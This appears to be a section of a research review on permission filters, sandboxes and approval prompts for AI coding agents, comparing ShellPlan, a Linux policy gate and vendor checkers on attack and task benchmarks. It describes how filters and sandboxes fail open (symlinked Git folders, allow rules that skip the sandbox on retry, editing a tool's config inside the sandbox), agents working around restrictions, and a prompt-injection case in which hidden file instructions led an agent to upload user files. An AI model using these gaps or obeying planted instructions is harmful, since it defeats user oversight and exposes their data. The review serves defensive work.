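### None of 4,174 attacks, and the gaps that remain

In *ParseGap*, ShellPlan under read-only policies admitted none of the 4,174 attack commands and none of the 316 benign commands that were not read-only. A filter that refused everything would get the same result, but ShellPlan admitted 149 of 161 ordinary read-only commands.

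The researchers then gave ten language models nine attack tasks each, with different filters in place:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | None |
| Filter modelled on Roo Code's | 56 | 2.1 milliseconds |
| Remote language model as judge | 6 | 6.1 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 1.3 milliseconds |

Zero successful attacks in 90 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. A larger test of 250 runs also had no successful attacks, although the models tried in 208 of them.

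These results are strong, but the same team wrote the defense and most of the attacks, and its own audits give some reason for caution. The first round of line-by-line review and fuzzing found 15 faults in ShellPlan, eight of them security flaws, and the second found 18, six of them security flaws. In the third round, on the version that produced the results above, none of 21 active attack probes succeeded under read-only policies, though an outside reviewer might still find faults.

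The third round did expose a gap under policies that allow writing in the project. ShellPlan protects Git's own records there, but it failed to recognize a prepared folder of such records that used symbolic links (files that point to other locations), and it allowed writes to the folder's settings. In a follow-up with 52 commands, Bash started scripts from the altered folder in 20 cases. ShellPlan started none because its other checks stopped the Git commands involved.

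The largest gap is programs that have no specification. A developer can let ShellPlan run a test suite, but the tests can do anything, so effect containment no longer applies. When the researchers replayed commands from real software projects under a policy that also allowed the test runner pytest, 44 of the 398 admitted commands, all of them authorized pytest runs, had effects that a read-only policy forbids. The design also does not cover secrecy, so a permitted file viewer may read a private key stored elsewhere on the computer.

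Because ShellPlan replaces the shell, it has to behave as Bash would. In replays of real coding sessions, all 343 commands compared produced the same output. ShellPlan admitted 434 of the 1,523 commands in a separate collection, and one gave a wrong result because a nested command received empty input instead of the piped text. A mismatch like this can spoil the agent's work, but it doesn't let an unchecked command run.

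ShellPlan prevents commands from being approved through misreading, because only one program reads the text. It also expands words itself, checks the result and escalates what it can't expand, which makes it less likely to approve a command whose meaning is unknown. An input that takes too long to check might stall the agent, and *ParseGap* doesn't cover denial of service. But the delay can't get a command approved, because ShellPlan starts nothing until it has an authorized plan.

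ShellPlan can also work with an existing agent. When an unmodified Codex sent all its shell commands through ShellPlan, ShellPlan stopped five attacks that had succeeded when Codex ran without it. In this setup, however, ShellPlan ran the commands from a separate low-privilege account outside Codex's sandbox, so it replaced the sandbox rather than adding to it.

### Actions that arrive in labelled fields

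An agent could also state each action in separate fields instead of command text, as Claude Code's file tools already do. A request to edit a file names the file in a path field, so the filter doesn't have to find it in a line of shell code. According to Anthropic, the tool rejects the request if Claude Code can't work out where the path leads. When the tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the check approved.

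*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) applies this idea to a wider range of actions on Linux. The gate receives an operation, its targets, each target's file system zone and, if the action gives the program by its path, a digest (fingerprint) of the program's file. It returns allow, ask or deny, and fails closed if it can't form an action or hits an internal error. The gate follows any symbolic links in a path before determining its zone, so a harmless-looking name doesn't help an adversary.

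Jing's system limits approvals far more tightly than Claude Code's saved "don't ask again" does. Each approval produces a single-use credential that covers only the exact operation, files, arguments and content the gate approved, so a repeated or altered request fails.

Most coding agents still produce command text. Jing's gate can also accept this text through a component that converts it into an action, which brings back a parser. The component does not interpret pipelines and nested commands, but Jing found that it once failed open on malformed text. It ignored the parsing error and returned an empty list of arguments, so the gate found no target to deny. Jing made the component report the error, which the gate treats as a refusal. Over the series of changes that included this fix, the number of wrongly allowed commands in an audit of 216 older cases fell from 42 to 30. Jing attributes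 20 of the remaining 30 to mistakes in adapting the cases from Windows, and the other 10, the only ones that could be blind spots in the gate, to differences in how the two systems protect files.

The gate gave the expected answer on all 61 cases in a fixed table, in two rounds. Since an author can tune rules to a fixed table, Jing also put 50 deliberate faults into the gate, one at a time, to check whether the tests would detect them. They detected 46. Three of the other faults pointed to missing test cases, and detection of the fourth depended on which files were present. The 92% detection rate measures how well the tests find faults, not how often the gate is right.

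In the most practical experiment, Jing ran 65 scripts with and without the gate. Without it, 25 had effects that the policy should have denied. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. However, the software in this experiment blocked only "deny" results and let actions marked "ask" go ahead, which counts as failing open under a policy that requires asking.

Jing chose this lenient setting because blocking the "ask" results as well stopped all eight harmless scripts. The gate had returned "ask" for comments and standard wrapper text at the top of each script, and none of its 532 "ask" results concerned a real action. Once Jing removed that text before the check, the stricter setting blocked the same 57 scripts as before and none of the harmless ones. Developers who can remove the wrapper text have no good reason to keep the lenient setting.

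Jing states the gate's limits unusually clearly. The gate judges each statement separately, so if one statement changes where the system looks for programs, the gate doesn't account for that change when it judges the next. It has no model of effects outside the file system, such as sending data over a network. It can recognize a renamed copy of a program by its fingerprint, but it can use that to make a decision only if someone maintains a list of known programs. Even in the successful experiment, the gate needed the full text of each script, because the command that starts a script shows only its name.

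A cautious rule can also catch faults it wasn't written to catch. One of Jing's rules sent every action without a file target to a person. When Jing relaxed it for programs that only print text, a recursive delete in the audit went from "ask" to "allow". The converter had failed to extract the delete's target, so the old rule had caught it. Jing added a condition that restored the prompt. Jing alone wrote the rules, test cases and deliberate faults, and warns that they may share blind spots.

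Typed actions prevent misreading only if the action is written as fields from the start. If it starts as text, the converter that turns it into fields can misread it. The filter also still can't tell what an action will do if it starts a program whose effects the fields don't describe. Exhaustion can now come from checking credentials, which requires reading the record of every credential the system has issued. That took about 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries and 218 milliseconds with 100,000, and a second record doubles the time. Jing proposes caching the record but hasn't built the cache. The system in the study had only 13 entries, so nobody would have noticed a delay yet.

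### A boundary that holds whatever the filter decides

Slides from UT Austin divide every permission system into two parts, what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. All the designs so far govern when the agent must ask, while a sandbox limits what it can access.

Claude Code's sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a shell command, and every program it starts, can reach. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. These limits don't depend on the command's text, so they apply whether the filter parsed the command incorrectly, couldn't parse it or checked only part of it. A sandbox doesn't stop the filter from wrongly allowing a command in any of these three cases, but it limits the damage the command can do.

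In *ParseGap*, Codex's read-only sandbox prevented every lasting file change in the program-behavior cases, 33 published attacks, and 28 attempts to alter the project, as long as no allow rule turned it off. Refused commands never run, so a sandbox can only help with commands that the filter approves. If approval turns the sandbox off, it is missing whenever it could help.

Suppose a filter wrongly approves a share *p* of hostile commands, and the sandbox fails to contain a share *q* of those. The share of hostile commands that do harm is *p* × *q* if the sandbox stays in place, and *p* if approval removes it. For Codex on the 55 program-behavior cases, *p* was 39 out of 55 and *q* was zero, so all the harm came from letting approval remove the sandbox.

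In Claude Code, as in Codex, an allow rule written to avoid a prompt can also let a command run outside the sandbox. Codex skips the sandbox from the start, whereas Claude Code does so only on a retry. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and an allow rule that matches the command approves this second attempt without a prompt. Users can turn the retry off or add a rule that always requires a prompt for it. ShellPlan avoids the problem by never changing the sandbox's settings.

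Claude Code handles another exception more carefully. Users can list commands that should always run outside the sandbox, such as a tool that doesn't work inside it. A line with several commands runs outside the sandbox only if all of them are on the list. The whole line stays inside if it changes directory, redirects output to a file or contains a nested command. Complexity therefore leads to more restriction here, and permission filters should treat it the same way.

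A sandbox can fail open as well. Claude Code's is off by default and isn't available on native Windows. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless `failIfUnavailable` is set to make it exit. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's file tools, hooks and connections to outside tools run without it. Anthropic advises anyone who wants all of them behind one boundary to run Claude Code itself in a container or similar environment.

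A sandbox offers little protection inside the permitted area. When Codex may edit a project, its sandbox also allows deletions there, because the operating system can't distinguish wanted from unwanted changes. Jing measured the same limit by running the 65 scripts under AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts programs, with a profile based on the gate's policy. Eight of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred. The gate had stopped all 25 because it could block a particular action even where writing is generally allowed.

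An agent's edits inside the sandbox can also cause damage outside it later. Anthropic warns that if users let a tool run outside the sandbox and the tool takes instructions from a project file, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run the tool with the user's full access.

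## What does it cost to refuse whatever the filter cannot read?

A strict filter interrupts people over harmless commands, makes some tasks fail and slows others down. Researchers have measured all three effects. The filter may also annoy people enough that they switch it off. The evidence for this is less direct, but it could be the most harmful effect, because the filter would no longer block dangerous commands.

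### Prompts for harmless commands

*ParseGap* tested the vendors' checkers and ShellPlan on the same 161 harmless read-only commands and 316 commands that were not read-only. ShellPlan parses each command once and runs the result itself. Under the study's read-only policy, a perfect filter would allow all 161 and none of the 316. The table's last column applies each escalation rate to a day in which an agent runs 200 harmless read-only commands.

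| Filter | Read-only commands escalated | Other commands wrongly allowed (of 316) | Prompts per 200 harmless commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 1.86% | 53 | 4 |
| Roo Code | 2.48% | 12 | 5 |
| OpenCode | 2.48% | 48 | 5 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.73% | 39 | 7 |
| ShellPlan | 7.45% | 0 | 15 |
| Continue | 11.18% | 18 | 22 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.39% | 2 | 35 |
| Codex | 22.98% | 2 | 46 |

The table leaves out Cline, whose standard check applied a different policy and escalated none of the 161 commands.

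Among the vendors' filters, fewer interruptions mostly come with more wrongly allowed commands. Roo Code would interrupt a developer about 5 times a day and wrongly allowed 12 commands, while Codex would interrupt about 46 times a day and wrongly allowed 2. The trade-off isn't fixed, since Continue did worse than Roo Code on both measures and ShellPlan did better than Codex on both.

ShellPlan's figure of 15 prompts a day is a rough estimate. ShellPlan escalated 12 of the 161 commands, and with a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 25 prompts. The escalation rate also depends on which commands are included. *ParseGap* started with 184 and dropped 20 script fragments that couldn't run on their own and 3 commands with macOS-only options. Including them raises ShellPlan's rate to 10.3% and Codex's to 31.0%. On a separate set of 160 ordinary read-only commands,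 ShellPlan escalated none.

### The same filter on real agent runs

The estimate changes more when the commands come from real work. In 48 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs, ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only commands (75.2%). In 12 runs by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, it allowed none of 108.

The zero arose because every command in the OpenHands runs began by changing to the project's directory with `cd`. ShellPlan doesn't track directory changes, so it escalates any command that contains one. The other frequent cause of escalation was `nl`, a program that numbers the lines of a file, which wasn't on the policy's list of permitted programs. Together, `cd` and `nl` account for 198 of the 221 escalations in the two sets of runs. If ShellPlan could handle both, and nothing else in those commands triggered an escalation, its coverage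 of all 564 commands would rise from 60.8% to 95.9%.

At the rate in the SWE-bench runs, ShellPlan would prompt about 50 times per 200 harmless commands, compared with 15 in the table. Codex covered 73.0% of the same commands, so it would prompt about 54 times per 200. ShellPlan's large advantage over Codex in the table almost disappears. A developer using OpenHands would have to answer a prompt for every command. A team would learn more about how often a filter will interrupt it by replaying its own agent's past commands than from any published rate.

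### Which tasks still get done

An escalation does little harm if the agent can finish the task another way. Besides the nine attacks, *ParseGap*'s benchmark gave each of ten models six standard development tasks and four that asked for shell features ShellPlan doesn't support, to see whether the model could recover from a refusal. The filters were a rule-based one modelled on Roo Code's, a remote language model acting as judge, and ShellPlan.

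The three filters enforced the same permissions, which allowed 15 inspection programs and denied three others. Escalated commands didn't run because nobody was there to approve them. The agent could try a different command, or read files with a separate tool, until it ran out of turns.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | All harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
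|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | None |
| Rule-based filter | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 | 2.1 milliseconds |
| Model as judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6.1 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.3 milliseconds |

The rule-based filter had the worst trade-off. With it, agents completed nine fewer harmless tasks than with no filter, and only six fewer attacks succeeded. ShellPlan stopped every attack, but agents completed 19 fewer harmless tasks. Fifteen of those were deliberately written to call for unsupported syntax. The other four were standard tasks, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.125).

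Smaller models accounted for most of the drop in completed tasks. The six frontier models completed all 60 of their harmless tasks without a filter and 56 with ShellPlan, including all 36 standard ones. The four smaller models, two of which have eight or nine billion parameters, completed 33 of 40 without the filter and 18 with it.

After a refusal, an agent has to work out what was wrong with its command and write another that does the same job. Across ten models, ShellPlan escalated at least one command in 54 harmless runs. The agents changed their shell command in 38 of those runs. They finished the task in 36 of the 54, 27 of them with a rewritten command. The smaller models were probably worse at finding a substitute, and some may have used up their turns trying.

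Whether stopping attacks is worth the lost tasks depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in 1,000 is an attack. At the benchmark's overall rates, using ShellPlan instead of no filter would make about 190 more harmless tasks fail per 1,000 and prevent about 0.7 successful attacks, so it would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more damage than about 275 failed tasks. Compared with the model judge, which already stops most attacks and blocks less work, ShellPlan would be worthwhile only if an attack did more damage than about 1,950 failed tasks. For standard tasks with frontier models, however, ShellPlan did not measurably increase failures, so even rare attacks would justify using it.

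### Waiting for an answer

The model judge adds a noticeable but small delay of about six seconds per task, and a person takes longer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds per prompt. At that pace, 46 prompts a day would take about six minutes.

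The agent can sit idle for much longer, because it waits until the developer notices the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives the drawback of the cautious default as being unable to start a large task and walk away. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

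### Refusals from the operating system

A sandbox avoids many prompts because the operating system enforces its limits without asking anyone, but the agent still has to cope when an operation fails. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how such limits affect agents' performance. They gave twelve coding agents 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each, first with full administrator access and then under restrictions like those many companies use. The strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to a fixed list of sites.

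Under the strictest policy, success rates for all twelve agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The agent running Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. Cost rose least for the agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under this policy because they required something it forbade. On the other 82, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points, and the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing the agents' administrator rights, before adding the network and file restrictions, accounted for 5.6 points of that 7.4-point drop.

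The agents rarely gave up. Timeouts made up about 59% of the additional failures and wrong solutions about 37%, while the share of runs that stopped early hardly changed. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code.

They could also predict which tasks the policy would affect most. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy, the agents' success rate fell slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, where the researchers had to write a new solution that complied with the policy, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

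These figures don't measure how much a command filter hinders agents, because the limits applied to files, networks and privileges regardless of how the command was written. The agents also learned of each limit only when an operation failed with an ordinary system error. A permission filter can instead give a reason with each refusal, as ShellPlan does. That should save some wasted effort, but the two experiments are too different to show how much.

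### What a 93% approval rate can show

Chen and Lin take the 93% approval rate as a sign that people no longer read permission prompts carefully. The figure comes from Anthropic's account of building auto mode, which doesn't break it down by how risky the requests were. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that it came from Claude Code usage data. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting an approval rate of 97%.

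A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention. If 3% of requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate is a poor measure of reviewers' attention when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and reviewers never refuse a harmless one. A reviewer who catches every dangerous request approves 99.0% of all requests. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of them, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, approves 99.9%.

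Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users don't approve everything, then, but they may reject a plan because another approach would be better, so the difference doesn't show how carefully they read commands.

Planting a dangerous request among ordinary ones is a much better test. Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands as their sessions went on, which is consistent with fatigue. But they were already missing about 83% at the start, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. The testers may have arrived with the habit of approving prompts or failed to recognize the danger.

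Yan's experiment also suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people refuse more unrequested actions. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who saw a prompt for every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and left only 10 prompts, but people approved the seven slightly more often, 46.1% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

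### What happens when people see the same warning again

Experiments on other software give stronger evidence that repetition reduces attention. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements while they looked at security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less and less as the weeks passed.

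Vance and colleagues slowed the decline by varying the warning's color, adding a symbol or making the warning move. People heeded the varied warnings 20 percent more of the time, according to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018).

Vance and colleagues criticized earlier laboratory studies for showing people unrealistically many warnings in a short session. That criticism is fair for web browsers, but a coding agent can produce dozens of prompts in an afternoon, so the studies may be more realistic for agents than for the software they examined. In one of them, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the text of a familiar message had changed.

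Harmless messages can cause the same problem. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments showing that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings. The effect is weaker when the warnings look different from the notifications or require a different response. In many coding agents, the prompt for a command that the filter couldn't parse looks much like the prompt for a routine file edit. The first prompt would probably get more attention if it looked different.

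In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. The share who said they had become less careful over time was also 33.6%, and people tend to underreport this kind of habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), another study of developers, hypothesizes that review gets worse as requests pile up within a session, but leaves this for others to test.

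The experiments support the worry about fatigue far better than the 93% figure does, but none of them shows what share of those approvals were careless.

### Switching the filter off

Some people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of those rules allow a language interpreter such as Python, and allowing an interpreter in practice permits almost anything.

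*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents affected users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. The paper attributes this choice to sessions that would otherwise produce hundreds of prompts. In 31 reports, a prompt appeared but didn't tell the user what the command would do to their files. The sample contains only incidents, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

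Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Automatic approval is therefore not always careless, since these users have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. That works for mistakes that develop slowly, but not for a single command that deletes something before anyone can react.

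A stricter filter can give less protection overall if more users turn it off. Suppose one filter stops every attack but 25% of users turn it off, while another stops 95% of attacks and only 5% turn it off. If attacks fall evenly on all users, the strict filter stops 75% of them and the lenient one about 90%. These numbers are invented, but even a security company may switch off a filter that disrupts its service. Cloudflare did so in 2019, when a faulty firewall rule overloaded its servers.

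Sandboxing can reduce permission prompts without removing protection. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Inside the sandbox, Claude Code can run most commands without asking because the operating system limits the damage they can do. This interrupts developers less, but some tasks will run into those limits, as they did for Davidovich and colleagues, which lowers the agent's success rate and raises its running costs.

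### When to ask and when to refuse

Asking the user works best when they are present, prompts are rare and the answer depends on something only they know. For example, a parser cannot determine whether a request to clean up branches was meant to include the ones on the server. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Refusing outright would waste the user's knowledge and block tasks that have no acceptable alternative, even when the user could have granted an exception in seconds.

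If the filter refers a command it can't read to a person, that person may not be able to read it either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line, which gives less information than any other common format. If the command is long and deeply nested, the person has to interpret it from that line, with less time than the software had. The prompt should at least identify the part that the filter couldn't read.

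In an interactive session, a filter can also refuse a command it cannot read, tell the agent why, and prompt the user only if the agent's attempt at a simpler command fails. In *ParseGap*'s benchmark, agents finished 27 of the 54 interrupted tasks by rewriting the command, so half of these tasks would have needed no prompt. Auto mode does something similar with commands its classifier blocks. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

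During an unattended run, the filter should refuse any command it cannot read, since nobody is there to answer a prompt. The developer may lose a night's work to a refusal but can grant the missing permission in the morning and run the task again, whereas a wrongly approved deletion may be permanent.

The main objection to refusing is that agents often carry on afterward, spending money on workarounds or finishing with a wrong result that looks complete. Unattended runs therefore need a spending limit and a cap on refusals, and should end with a list of everything the filter refused. Anthropic originally designed auto mode to end an unattended run after the same number of blocked actions that would bring in a person in an interactive session. Teams can also prevent many refusals by testing a known solution under the policy beforehand, as Davidovich and colleagues did, and granting any specific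 permission it needs.

The case for refusing is weakest in a disposable container that has no network access and holds no passwords or private data, because a bad command there can do little damage. Anthropic provides a container setup for Claude Code so that it can run unattended, without a person approving each action. Even limited network access makes the case for refusing stronger. In a case reported to Anthropic, its Cowork product ran in a sealed virtual machine that could still reach Anthropic's own service. Instructions hidden in a file led the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service, and every network request went to an approved address.
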